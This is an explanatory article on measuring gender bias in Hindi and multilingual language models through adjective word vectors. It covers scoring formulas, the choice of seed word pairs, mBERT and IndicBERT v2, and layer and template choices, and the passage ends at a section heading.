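# Measuring gender bias in Hindi and multilingual language models from the word vectors of adjectives

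## The models, the languages and the meanings of gender bias

Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding, and words with similar meanings usually have similar vectors. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used this property to look for gender bias by checking whether the vector for an occupation or adjective is closer to the vector for "woman" or "man". Most of this work is on English, but a smaller literature applies the method to Hindi and neighbouring languages, often using multilingual models.

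*Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations* (Malik, Dev and colleagues, 2021) lists seven adjectives that Indian society stereotypically attaches to women, including *gharelu* ("domestic") and the Hindi words for "beautiful", "sweet" and "weak". It compares them with seven adjectives for men, including the words for "brave" and "strong". In the Hindi word vectors examined, the women's list was closer than the men's list to words like "woman", "girl" and "wife". The gap was large, 1.21 on a scale that runs roughly from −2 to 2, where 0 means no difference. That figure is for the lists as a whole, and *gharelu* has no separate score. If a model does place *gharelu* nearer to "woman" than to "man", can we infer anything from that about how Hindi speakers use the word?

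### Word vectors

Word vectors build on a proposal made in the 1950s by the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word can work out that it is a leafy green from sentences in which it is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, because "spinach" or "chard" might appear in similar sentences.

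A computer can exploit the same regularity by counting. It goes through a large body of text and records how often each word occurs within, say, four words of every other word. Some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for English Wikipedia look like this:

| | near "computer" | near "data" | near "pie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 |

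Each row is a vector. The simplest way to compare two vectors is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers position by position and adds up the results. This gives 2×0 + 8×0 + 442×60 = 26,520 for "cherry" and "strawberry", and 2×3,325 + 8×3,982 + 442×5 = 40,716 for "cherry" and "information". By this measure, "cherry" is more similar to "information" than to "strawberry".

The trouble is length. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and "information" has a very long vector because its counts are so high. Long vectors produce large dot products with almost anything, a bias that Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university lecture slides, also points out. The usual remedy is the cosine, which divides the dot product by both lengths:

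cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. "Cherry" and "strawberry" now score above 0.99, and "cherry" and "information" about 0.02, the order one would expect. The choice between the two measures matters for Hindi because Malik and colleagues compared words by cosine, whereas Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024), in *Akal Badi ya Bias*, scored adjectives with a dot product.

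Raw counts make unwieldy vectors, with one position for every word in the vocabulary and zeros in most positions. Later methods such as word2vec train a small model to predict which words occur near each other, and keep the few hundred numbers that the model learns for each word. *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (Kirtane and Anand, 2022) applied another method, fastText, to both languages. fastText also learns from fragments of words, so two forms with the same stem or ending share part of their vectors. Vectors of this kind are interpreted by their positions relative to each other, because the individual numbers have no readable meaning.

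If the vector for *gharelu* ("domestic") is close to the vector for "woman", the cause is in the training text. Writers may call women domestic more often than they call men domestic. But Hindi newspapers also use *gharelu* in the phrase for domestic violence, and reports of domestic violence mention women, which could by itself draw the word towards "woman" even if nobody had described a woman as domestic. The phrases for domestic flights and domestic markets also use *gharelu*, and these pull it towards unrelated words.

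Word2vec, fastText and GloVe give each word one static vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs and averages over all these uses. Malik and colleagues tested GloVe vectors for the figure of 1.21. Newer models compute a contextual vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it, so *gharelu* gets one vector in a report on violence and another in a report on air fares. Contextual vectors are more precise, but none of them is obviously the vector for *gharelu* in general, so anyone who wants to score the word by itself has to construct one.

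### mBERT and IndicBERT v2

Two contextual models matter most for the Hindi evidence. Both are encoders, which turn a sentence into vectors but do not write replies.

mBERT is the multilingual version of BERT, a model that Google introduced in 2018. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, its training text came from the 104 languages with the largest Wikipedias. Training hides 15% of the words in a passage, and the model has to predict them from the words on either side. Nobody labels anything by hand. After training, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for a blank: for "Hello I'm a ___ model", the card lists "model" first with about 10% and "world" next with about 5%. mBERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

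Because the Wikipedias differ greatly in size, mBERT's developers sampled the small ones out of proportion to their size. Indian languages still had little text to sample. Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind*, count 11 of them among mBERT's 104 languages. They note that the Hindi Wikipedia had 153,000 articles in November 2022, while the other Indian-language Wikipedias had a few thousand each.

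Doddapaneni and colleagues, most of them at AI4Bharat, a research group in Madras, built IndicBERT v2 so that Indian languages would not have to share the model's capacity with a hundred others. It learns by the same hidden-word task and differs mainly in its training text and size. The table gives the amount of text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

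| | mBERT | IndicBERT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 | 2022 |
| Training text | Wikipedia | 20.9 billion tokens, mostly news |
| Languages | 104, of which 11 Indian | 23 Indian languages and English |
| Parameters | 172 million | 278 million |
| Layers | 12 | 12 |
| Numbers per vector | 768 | 768 |

Hindi supplies 6.1 billion of IndicBERT v2's tokens. The extra text improves its performance. Averaged over the Indian languages tested, IndicBERT v2 correctly classified 88.3% of product reviews as positive or negative, while mBERT classified 69.5% correctly. On a test of everyday reasoning with two possible answers per question, mBERT got 51.7% right, barely better than guessing.

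Doddapaneni and colleagues had people check each website before collecting text from it to train IndicBERT v2. They then removed passages containing words from a long list of offensive terms, which cut the collection from 23.1 to 20.9 billion tokens. This kind of filter catches open abuse of women but misses a polite sentence that assumes housework is a wife's job. They made no other attempt to reduce bias, and they warn that the model may have absorbed any biases in the news.

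The other feature is specific to the version that Hada and colleagues used, AI4Bharat's *IndicBERTv2-MLM-Sam-TLM* (2022). It was also trained on pairs of sentences that are translations of each other, where the model can use the English sentence to fill a gap in the Hindi one. English usage can therefore influence the Hindi vectors, and an association found in them need not have come from Hindi text.

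Both models predate today's large chat models. AI4Bharat uploaded the weights of this version of IndicBERT on 14 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Researchers still use both models to study bias because they give access to information that some measurements need. For instance, *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested mBERT, IndicBERT v2 and three other encoders on 313 pairs of sentences about social groups in the Indian state of Goa. One sentence of each pair fits a local stereotype, and the other swaps in a different group. The study used encoders because its method needs the probabilities of hidden words.

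In English, IndicBERT v2 preferred the stereotype in 62.3% of pairs and mBERT in 53.4%, where 50% would mean no preference. In Konkani, the language of Goa, both scored close to 50%. But in a control test, IndicBERT v2 rated a sensible Konkani sentence above a nonsense one 91.4% of the time, while mBERT did so only 43.5% of the time, which is below chance. mBERT's even score in Konkani therefore reflects a failure to process the language, not fairness. An adjective that shows no gender lean in a weak model may reflect the same failure. The study has little to offer on gender itself, since only 12 of its pairs concern men and women. Barbosa and colleagues add that their results may not carry over to the text-generating models that most people now use.

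### Gender in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, and other words in the sentence have to agree with the noun's class. It applies to nouns for things as well as people. Hindi has two genders, masculine and feminine, and the word for "river" is feminine, as Kirtane and Anand point out. Marathi, the main language of the Indian state of Maharashtra, also has a neuter gender. Bengali has no grammatical gender.

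Unlike English "he" and "she", Hindi pronouns do not mark gender, and *vah* is used for both. The verb often marks it instead, so "went" is *gaya* for a man and *gayi* for a woman. Some adjectives change in the same way, but *gharelu* has only one form.

These facts cause problems for methods designed for English. A common one measures gender by the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", but Hindi uses the same word for both, as Malik and colleagues found when they translated English word lists. Researchers on Hindi use nouns such as "man" and "woman" instead. This brings grammatical gender into the measurement, because "woman" is also a feminine noun and appears alongside feminine word forms. Bengali is a useful comparison because it has no grammatical gender. If the vector of a Bengali adjective is closer to "woman" than to "man", agreement with feminine nouns cannot be the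 cause.

### Four things called gender bias

Kirtane and Anand observe that definitions of bias vary between studies. At least four are in use, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

An association inside a model is a relation between vectors and does not depend on any particular sentence. Malik and colleagues measure this kind of association for their adjective lists and report a value of 1.21. Kirtane and Anand measure how occupations and emotions are associated with gender in fastText.

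A skew in word use is a property of the text, whether or not anybody trains a model on it. For example, a year of Hindi newspapers is skewed if the writers describe five women as *gharelu* for every man.

Bias can also mean that a sentence expresses a stereotype, which takes a reader to recognise. "A good wife is domestic" expresses one, while "The survey asked women about domestic work" does not, despite having much the same vocabulary. A sentence can also be sexist without a telling adjective, as in the Indian saying that raising a daughter is like watering a neighbour's garden. Hada and colleagues treat bias in this sense, as something people judge. In workshops with young women in Lucknow, they found that Hindi has no word for "bias" as English uses it. The usual translations mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion.

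The last meaning of gender bias is unequal behaviour by a system that people use. A program translating from Hindi into English has to turn *vah* into "he" or "she". If it writes "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses when the Hindi doesn't indicate gender, it treats men and women differently. This can happen regardless of any single adjective's vector.

Bias in word vectors is easier to measure than the other three kinds of bias, but it may not predict them. There is some reason to expect a link, because vectors come from text and a strong enough skew in the text should leave a trace in them. But the example of domestic violence shows that an association can arise without a stereotype, and when Hada and colleagues used female-leaning adjectives to search for biased Hindi sentences, they found almost none. Inferring a model's behaviour from its vectors is no safer. Malik and colleagues warn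 that their measurements may not match the bias of finished applications, which they could not check because they lacked reliable Hindi test data. A survey of methods for removing bias, which Hada and colleagues cite, found no strong correlation between measurements taken inside language models and measurements of how the models perform on tasks.

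## Scoring an adjective on the man–woman direction

The usual way to score a single word for gender comes from work on English. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) measured which occupations lay closer to "she" and which to "he" in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. By this measure, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were the most female occupations, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" the most male. The same arithmetic works for adjectives, and "man" and "woman" can replace the pronouns, as in the Hindi studies.

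### The calculation

Take the vectors for "man" and "woman" and subtract "woman" from "man", position by position. The result is the gender direction. The gender score is the dot product of the adjective's vector with this direction:

score = w · (m − f)

Here w is the adjective, m is "man" and f is "woman". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic:

- man = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
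- woman = (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- adjective = (0.6, −0.48, 0.64)

The vectors for "man" and "woman" have the same first number, which might reflect something the words share, such as referring to adults. Subtracting "woman" from "man" removes it and leaves the gender direction (0, 1.2, 0). The adjective's score is 0.6×0 + (−0.48)×1.2 + 0.64×0 = −0.576, which is negative, so the adjective leans female.

Comparing the adjective with each seed word separately gives the same score, because w · (m − f) equals w · m − w · f. The dot product is 0.192 with "man" and 0.768 with "woman", and 0.192 − 0.768 = −0.576. All three vectors have length one, so these dot products are also cosines, and the score is the adjective's similarity to "man" minus its similarity to "woman". An adjective that closely resembles both words can therefore score zero, and one that resembles neither can still lean female if it is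 slightly more similar to "woman" than to "man".

The dot product no longer equals the difference between the cosines when vector lengths vary. Doubling the adjective's vector to (1.2, −0.96, 1.28) leaves its direction unchanged, so the cosines are still 0.192 and 0.768, but the dot product doubles to −1.152. A ranking by dot product would then place this adjective as more female than a word of length one that scores −0.9, although it leans less female by cosine.

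Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this by first scaling every vector to length one. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, advise against this scaling. In word2vec and GloVe, a vector's length is related to how often the word occurs. Suppose an adjective has no association with gender in the text, and "man" occurs far more often than "woman". Under idealised conditions, the adjective's dot products with the two unscaled seed vectors are equal, but its cosines with them are not. Scaling the seed vectors can therefore give the adjective a gender association that isn't in the text. Their proof covers only models that work like word2vec and GloVe, so it doesn't show whether to scale vectors from mBERT or IndicBERT v2.

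### Rescaling and thresholds

Calling an adjective female-leaning requires a cutoff between the male and female sides, and the obvious choice is zero. Jiao and Luo (2021), in *Gender Bias Hidden Behind Chinese Word Embeddings*, used this cutoff for 466 Chinese adjectives that can describe people, with the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she" as the direction. One method of training the vectors put 283 adjectives on the male side and 183 on the female side. Another method, applied to the same news text, put 316 on the male side and 150 on the female side, so at least 33 adjectives changed sides.

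A score of zero means that an adjective is equally similar to the two seed words, which is not quite the same as being neutral. In the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, the word "male" falls on the female side, though not as far as "female" does. They speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" are responsible, since writers tend to mention a man's sex where people expect a woman.

Ordinary scores are close to zero. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 48,088 common English words with ten seed pairs. The average cosine-based score was almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.053. A real adjective scoring −0.05 is therefore unremarkable, since it is within one standard deviation of the average. The −0.576 in the example above would be about eleven standard deviations from the average, which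 is possible only because the vectors are made up.

Many studies rescale the scores before they set a threshold. Confusingly, the word "normalise" can refer to this step as well as to scaling vectors to length one. A common version is min-max scaling, which stretches or squeezes a list of scores to run from 0 to 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest score in the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, whatever they were before. Here are five invented adjectives that all lean slightly male, scaled first by themselves and then together with a sixth adjective that leans female:

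| Adjective | Raw score | Scaled, five words | Scaled, six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F | −0.09 | – | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.2, A and B count as female-leaning in the list of five, although both are closer to "man" than to "woman". When F is added to the list, neither counts as female-leaning, even though their vectors haven't changed. A threshold on min-max scores picks out the words nearest the female end of a particular list, so it can't show that any of them leans female. A threshold of 0.2 also isn't comparable between models, because each model has its own lowest and highest scores.

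Standard scores, which subtract the list's average and divide by its standard deviation, have a milder form of the same problem. In a list of mostly male-leaning words, a word that leans weakly male gets a female score because it is less male than the list's average. Reporting the raw scores too would address both problems, as would taking the average and spread from a large sample of the vocabulary, which Zhang and colleagues did. Hada and colleagues normalised their Hindi scores before choosing a threshold, but don't give the formula.

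### Other formulas for the same comparison

Several other measures compare an adjective with "man" and "woman". The table shows four of them for the worked example, first with the adjective's original vector and then with that vector doubled. The sign ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector.

| Measure | Formula for one seed pair | Original | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | w · (m − f) | −0.576 | −1.152 |
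| Cosine difference | cos(w, m) − cos(w, f) | −0.576 | −0.576 |
| RIPA | w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖ | −0.480 | −0.960 |
| Relative Norm Distance | ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖ | +0.590 | +0.669 |

All four measures place the adjective on the female side. Relative Norm Distance has the opposite sign because it measures distance, and the adjective is further from "man" than from "woman".

The two words in a single pair can differ in more than gender, so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". For each pair, they subtracted the midpoint of the two vectors from each vector. They then ran a principal component analysis on the results, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction, g, accounted for most of the variation, and an adjective with vector w has the score w · g. Kirtane and Anand built a direction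 for Hindi in the same way from six pairs of nouns.

Combining pairs reduces the influence of each pair's oddities. However, the score no longer breaks down into similarity to one word minus similarity to another, so it is harder to see why an adjective scores as it does. The analysis also doesn't show which end of the direction is male, so someone has to check this with a word like "father". The method also needs sensible pairs. If "woman" is paired with "son" and "daughter" with "man", each difference contains age as well as gender. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, kept the same English seed words but shuffled the pairs. The resulting direction still had gendered words at its ends but no longer separated male from female ones. "She" and "his" ended up side by side.

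The Relational Inner Product Association (RIPA), proposed by Ethayarajh and colleagues, scales the gender direction to length one but does not rescale the adjective's vector. With one seed pair, this divides every adjective's score by the same number, so the ranking is the same as with the plain dot product, and after min-max scaling the scores are identical too. The division matters when comparing seed pairs, because the plain dot product allows higher scores for a pair of less similar words. In the Google News vectors, for example, "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77. If both have length one, their difference has a length of about 0.68, so no adjective of length one can score beyond 0.68 in either direction. With RIPA, the limit is the length of the adjective's vector, whichever pair is used. With several pairs, RIPA uses the first principal component of their differences as the gender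 direction.

RIPA's main attraction is that for word2vec it has a meaning in terms of the text. Under idealised conditions,

RIPA(w) = k × log [ p(w | man) / p(w | woman) ]

where p(w | man) is the probability of finding the adjective near "man", and k is the same for every adjective. An adjective that is equally likely near both words scores zero, and one that is twice as likely near "woman" scores −k × log 2. This interpretation doesn't extend to mBERT or IndicBERT v2. RIPA also comes without a significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that a chance association is more likely when a word has rarely occurred near the seed words, and the vectors alone don't record how often it did.

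**WEAT.** The Word Embedding Association Test starts from the cosine difference, averaged over several words for men and several for women:

s(w) = average cos(w, men's words) − average cos(w, women's words)

This is a perfectly good score for one adjective. It ignores the length of the adjective's vector, and the seed words don't have to come in pairs. But WEAT goes on to compare two lists of words, A and B, and reports an effect size:

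effect size = (average s over A − average s over B) / standard deviation of s over both lists

Malik and colleagues found an effect size of 1.21 for their two lists of Hindi adjectives. An effect size can't be used to score a single adjective such as *gharelu* ("domestic"), even by comparing it with a single male adjective. With one word per list, the standard deviation is exactly half the gap between the two words' scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. When Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat" using the seed words "womanly" and "manly", the effect size was 2.0, although the gap in s was only 0.001.

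The same applies, less severely, to longer lists, because the effect size measures how cleanly two lists separate, and they can separate cleanly by a tiny margin. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) uses WEAT to check machine-generated training text in ten Indian languages, with handmade lists of 18 to 20 terms per language. It treats values above about 1.0 as a sign of stronger stereotyping. That is reasonable for flagging a large collection of text, but a value of 1.0 does not identify which words are responsible or how far any of them leans.

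**Relative Norm Distance.** This measure averages the vectors of the men's words and those of the women's words, then compares the adjective's distance to each average. It works for a single adjective and needs no pairing. But the score depends on vector length in a way that is hard to interpret. In the last row of the table, doubling the adjective's vector raises the score from 0.590 to 0.669, instead of doubling it or leaving it unchanged. The score also shifts for every adjective when the men's words differ more among themselves, because their average vector becomes shorter.

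Kirtane and Anand use Relative Norm Distance, which adds up the distances over a whole list, so adjectives that lean in opposite directions cancel out. They also use the Embedding Coherence Test, which ranks the words on a list by similarity to the men's average and again by similarity to the women's, and checks how well the rankings agree. In their Hindi vectors, words for anger were the most biased of four groups of emotion words by the Embedding Coherence Test and the least biased by Relative Norm Distance.

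The choice of formula can change which side a word falls on. For each of ten English seed pairs, Zhang and colleagues checked whether RIPA and the cosine difference put each of 320 professions on the same side. Agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The formulas disagree because RIPA keeps the seed vectors at their original lengths. Disagreements were most common, with a kappa of 0.64, for "woman" and "man", the English counterpart of the pair that researchers use in Hindi.

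### Seed words for Hindi and Bengali

Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred "she" and "he" to "woman" and "man" because the pronouns are frequent and have fewer other meanings. "Man" can refer to humanity, and it is also a verb and an exclamation. Hindi and Bengali have no such pair of pronouns. Hindi *vah* means "he" or "she", and *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (Gupta, Ramesh and Singh, 2021) also lists the polite *ve* and the colloquial *vo*, neither of which marks gender. The Bengali pronoun *se* doesn't either. If both seed words are *vah*, the gender direction is a vector minus itself, so every adjective scores zero.

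That leaves nouns. The last six pairs in the table are the ones Kirtane and Anand used. Each has some complication.

| Pair | Meaning | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| *aadmi*, *aurat* | man, woman | *aadmi* also means "person" |
| *purush*, *mahila* | man, woman | *purush* is also the term for "person" in grammar, as in "first person" |
| *pati*, *patni* | husband, wife | *pati* also ends words such as *rashtrapati* ("president") |
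| *pita*, *maa* | father, mother | *pita* is formal, *maa* is intimate |
| *beta*, *beti* | son, daughter | parents also call a daughter *beta* |
| *ladka*, *ladki* | boy, girl | both refer to young people |
| *raja*, *rani* | king, queen | both suggest royalty and old stories |

The most serious problem is probably that *aadmi* can mean either "man" or "person". *Aurat* means only "woman", so *aadmi* minus *aurat* is partly a contrast between people in general and women. An adjective that applies to anyone, such as "tired" or "honest", could score as male because it often describes people. Newspaper text adds another distortion because *aadmi* is part of the name of the Aam Aadmi Party, the "common man's party". Bengali has a similar problem with *lok*, an everyday word for a man that also means "person".

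*Purush* and *mahila* match better in tone, but both are formal words, more common in news reports than in family conversation. *Pati* is a problem specifically in fastText vectors like those of Kirtane and Anand, where words that share an ending influence each other. *Rashtrapati* may influence the vector for *pati*, which would pull the male end of the direction towards politics. *Beta* and *beti*, like *ladka* and *ladki*, differ by the same endings that mark masculine and feminine adjectives, so a direction built from them partly reflects grammatical gender.

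English word lists can't always be translated directly into Hindi. When Gupta and colleagues translated the WEAT lists, some words had no equivalent and others became the same Hindi word, so they had to change the lists. Hada and colleagues write that they used the Hindi words for man and woman, but don't specify which ones. They could have used *aadmi* and *aurat* or *purush* and *mahila*, and the choice could affect which adjectives they classified as female-leaning.

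### How much the seed pair changes the score

The choice of seed pair affects the score a lot, at least in English. Zhang and colleagues scored their 320 professions with each of ten seed pairs. Only about a quarter of the professions stayed on the same side, male or female, with all ten, whether they used RIPA or the cosine difference. By RIPA, "surgeon" scored as male with "she" and "he" but as female with "woman" and "man". On average, switching from one pair to another moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. The score also depended on the form of the word. By cosine difference, with "she" and "he" as seeds, "surgeon" scored as male and "surgeons" as female.

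Ethayarajh and colleagues had argued that RIPA is robust to a change of word pair, as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. For example, they said that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" should hardly matter. When Zhang and colleagues made that replacement, 91 of the 320 professions switched between leaning male and leaning female. The cosine between the difference vectors of two pairs was 0.5 on average, compared with zero for random words. The vectors are therefore quite similar, but they differ enough that a word with a score near zero can easily switch sides. A profession with a strong lean is less likely to switch.

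Two tests of the word pair "woman" and "man" on the Google News vectors seem to contradict each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowdworkers for words that capture gender stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football", and took the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender. The woman–man pair put 83% of these words on the expected side. Zhang and colleagues used 58 words for character traits, such as "compassionate" and "assertive", from a 1970s psychological inventory of traits considered desirable in women or in men. The same pair did barely better than chance on these words, with a kappa of 0.07 when they were scored by cosine difference. "Mother" and "father" did best at 0.45, and "girl" and "boy" scored slightly below zero.

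The contrast probably arises because crowdworkers name the most blatant examples they can think of, while "gentle" and "loyal" describe men fairly often. Many of the interesting adjectives describe character, so the method's success with occupations and hobbies may not carry over to them.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 sets of English word vectors for each combination of text and method, changing only the random starting point. They scored several word lists, including one of 230 adjectives, and measured the reliability of the scores with Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 or more usually counts as acceptable. Scores for most words were acceptably stable across training runs, though less so for rare words. Scores were also generally consistent across 23 seed pairs.

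The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because alpha describes the reliability of an average over all the pairs. If the scores from any two pairs have an average correlation of r, and there are n pairs, then alpha is roughly

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 23 pairs, a correlation of only 0.1 between pairs is enough for an alpha of 0.72. The same correlation would give 0.40 with the six pairs that Kirtane and Anand used for Hindi, and 0.10 with the single pair that Hada and colleagues used. An average over many pairs can therefore be reliable even when each pair alone is not.

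However, averaging can't fix a badly chosen set of seed words. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 sets of seed words from earlier research and found little guidance on how to select them. When van der Togt and colleagues repeated the study, they compared several published sets, all meant to represent "female", with the word "unpleasantness". The similarity varied greatly from set to set.

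One simple precaution is to report how much a word's score varies with the choice of seed pair. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings (2023)* scores each English word with every available seed pair and reports the minimum, median and maximum. A Hindi study could do the same for *gharelu* with the seven pairs in the table above. If the word leaned female under all seven, the double meaning of *aadmi* could hardly explain the result. If it leaned female with "husband" and "wife" but not with "man" and "woman", that would suggest an association with marriage more than with women in general.

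## Getting a word vector out of mBERT or IndicBERT

The gender score needs one vector for each adjective and one for each seed word, but mBERT and IndicBERT v2 produce a separate vector for each piece of each word at each layer. Getting a single vector for *gharelu* ("domestic") requires choosing what sentence to put it in, which layer to read and how to combine the vectors of its pieces.

Both models produce vectors at the input level and at each of 12 layers, which makes 13 levels. With three ways of combining the pieces and three kinds of context, one model can produce 13 × 3 × 3 = 117 different vectors for *gharelu*. Hada and colleagues name the two encoders they used to score Hindi adjectives, but don't say which layer, context or method of combining pieces they chose.

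### Word pieces

An encoder has a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. Common words are in it whole, and a program called the tokenizer builds the rest from fragments. mBERT's tokenizer starts at the beginning of a word, takes the longest matching piece in the vocabulary, and carries on from there. For *gharelu*, the result might look like this (the split is an illustration and doesn't come from either model):

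*gharelu* → *ghar* + *elu*

*Ghar* is Hindi for "home", and *elu* means nothing by itself. At the input level, *ghar* has the same vector here as when it is the word for "home", apart from an adjustment for its position, so a researcher who kept only the first piece would score "home" instead of "domestic". Averaging the two pieces would reduce the problem but not remove it. In the layers above, the pieces influence each other, so the vector for *ghar* can reflect the whole word.

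IndicBERT v2 probably splits fewer Hindi words than mBERT. The two models have the same number of layers and the same vector size, so most of IndicBERT v2's 106 million extra parameters must be in its vocabulary. At 768 numbers per piece, that is enough for well over 100,000 more pieces, and the vocabulary covers 24 languages instead of mBERT's 104. Even so, any long list of adjectives will include both whole words and words split into several pieces, and the ending of a feminine adjective can become a separate piece with its own vector.

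### Layers

A piece's input vector doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. Each layer then mixes in information from the other pieces, so by the last layer the vector reflects how the word is used in that sentence. This makes it less useful for scoring the word in general.

In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in BERT models for single languages. They averaged each word's vectors over 100 sentences, then checked whether word pairs that people rate as similar also have similar vectors. The table gives the correlation between vector similarity and the human ratings.

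| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.503 | 0.513 | 0.505 | 0.402 | 0.390 |
| Finnish | 0.445 | 0.466 | 0.430 | 0.374 | 0.286 |

Averaging several lower layers worked better than using any single one. When the researchers fed in each word alone, averaging the layers up to layer 6 gave a correlation of 0.561 across the languages tested, compared with 0.218 for the top six layers.

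None of the languages was Indian, but *IndicSentEval* (2024) found a similar pattern for six Indian languages. It trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic properties from each layer's vectors. For encoders, the classifiers were generally more accurate in the lower layers. One exception was a test of word order, which is a property of the sentence rather than of any single word.

Grammatical gender may be another reason to avoid the upper layers in Hindi. Schröter and Basirat's *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tried to predict the grammatical gender of nouns from mBERT's vectors in seven languages, including Arabic, German and Russian. This was easier with vectors from the higher layers. If the same is true of Hindi, a score from the last layer will reflect grammatical gender more than one from a lower layer. Many studies of mBERT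 nevertheless use the last layer, including most of the gender studies described below.

### Combining the pieces

Researchers usually average the vectors of a word's pieces. Some keep only the first piece's vector. Others use the vector of the marker at the start of every input to a BERT-type model, which developers use to classify whole sentences.

The start marker is a poor choice for scoring words. Vulić and colleagues got worse results when they included it in the average, in every language and model they tried. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) compared six ways of getting a vector for a word, using each to measure gender bias in English occupations. The two methods that relied on the start marker agreed only weakly with the other four and with each other.

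### The word alone, in a template or in real sentences

The simplest option is to feed in the word alone, but an encoder learns from passages of text, so a single word is an unusual input. A second option is to put every word into the same template sentence. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which compares extraction methods in ten language models, uses "What is the meaning of the word ___?" A third option is to average the word's vectors over real sentences that contain it. The same paper uses 50 random sentences per word.

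Researchers often choose templates such as "This is the ___" because they seem to add no meaning of their own. Delobelle and colleagues tested this assumption by drawing 20 random sets of ten occupations from lists of stereotypically female and male jobs and measuring the bias of each set with different templates. If the templates were neutral, a set that scored high with one should also score high with the others. With vectors from the start marker, the correlations between templates were often weak and sometimes negative. Scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slight negative correlation, although the two templates consist of the same words. The results were more stable with the vector of the occupation itself.

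They also compared the words that the model predicts for the blank in each template, using a measure that is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Compared with "This is the ___", "Here is the ___" scored 0.56 and "The ___ is a person" scored 2.35. "The ___ is an engineer", which is clearly not neutral, scored 4.70. So a template that seems neutral to a reader can still change the model's predictions.

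A Hindi template also has to avoid marking gender. *Vah ___ hai* ("he or she is ___") works because *hai* is the same for both. In the past tense, the verb would be *tha* for a man or *thi* for a woman, and the adjective's vector would include some of that gender information.

In tests by Vulić and colleagues, the best word vectors came from real sentences containing the word, and ten sentences per word were almost as good as 100. Using sentences instead of the word alone improved mBERT's vectors much more than those of single-language models, which suggests that sentence context is especially important for mBERT. Even with real sentences, mBERT's vectors captured word meaning far less well than those of single-language models, including in English and German, where mBERT had plenty of training text.

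However, a vector that captures meaning well isn't necessarily better for measuring stereotypes. The score for *gharelu* may differ depending on whether its sentences come from crime reports or business news. That is reasonable if the study is about a particular collection of text, but researchers who use different collections shouldn't expect the same score.

The advantage of templates may be small. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) estimated the direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns for things in Spanish and French. They did this with templates and with Wikipedia sentences, then removed the direction from the vectors. Removing a good direction should erase the difference between masculine and feminine nouns for things but preserve the difference between pairs such as *actor* and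 *actriz* ("actress"). Xiao and Li conclude that templates are better, but on their combined measure templates scored higher in only three of the six pairings of model and language, and Wikipedia sentences scored higher in the other three. With mBERT in Spanish, templates scored 0.870 and Wikipedia sentences 0.884.

### Comparing the methods in Indian languages

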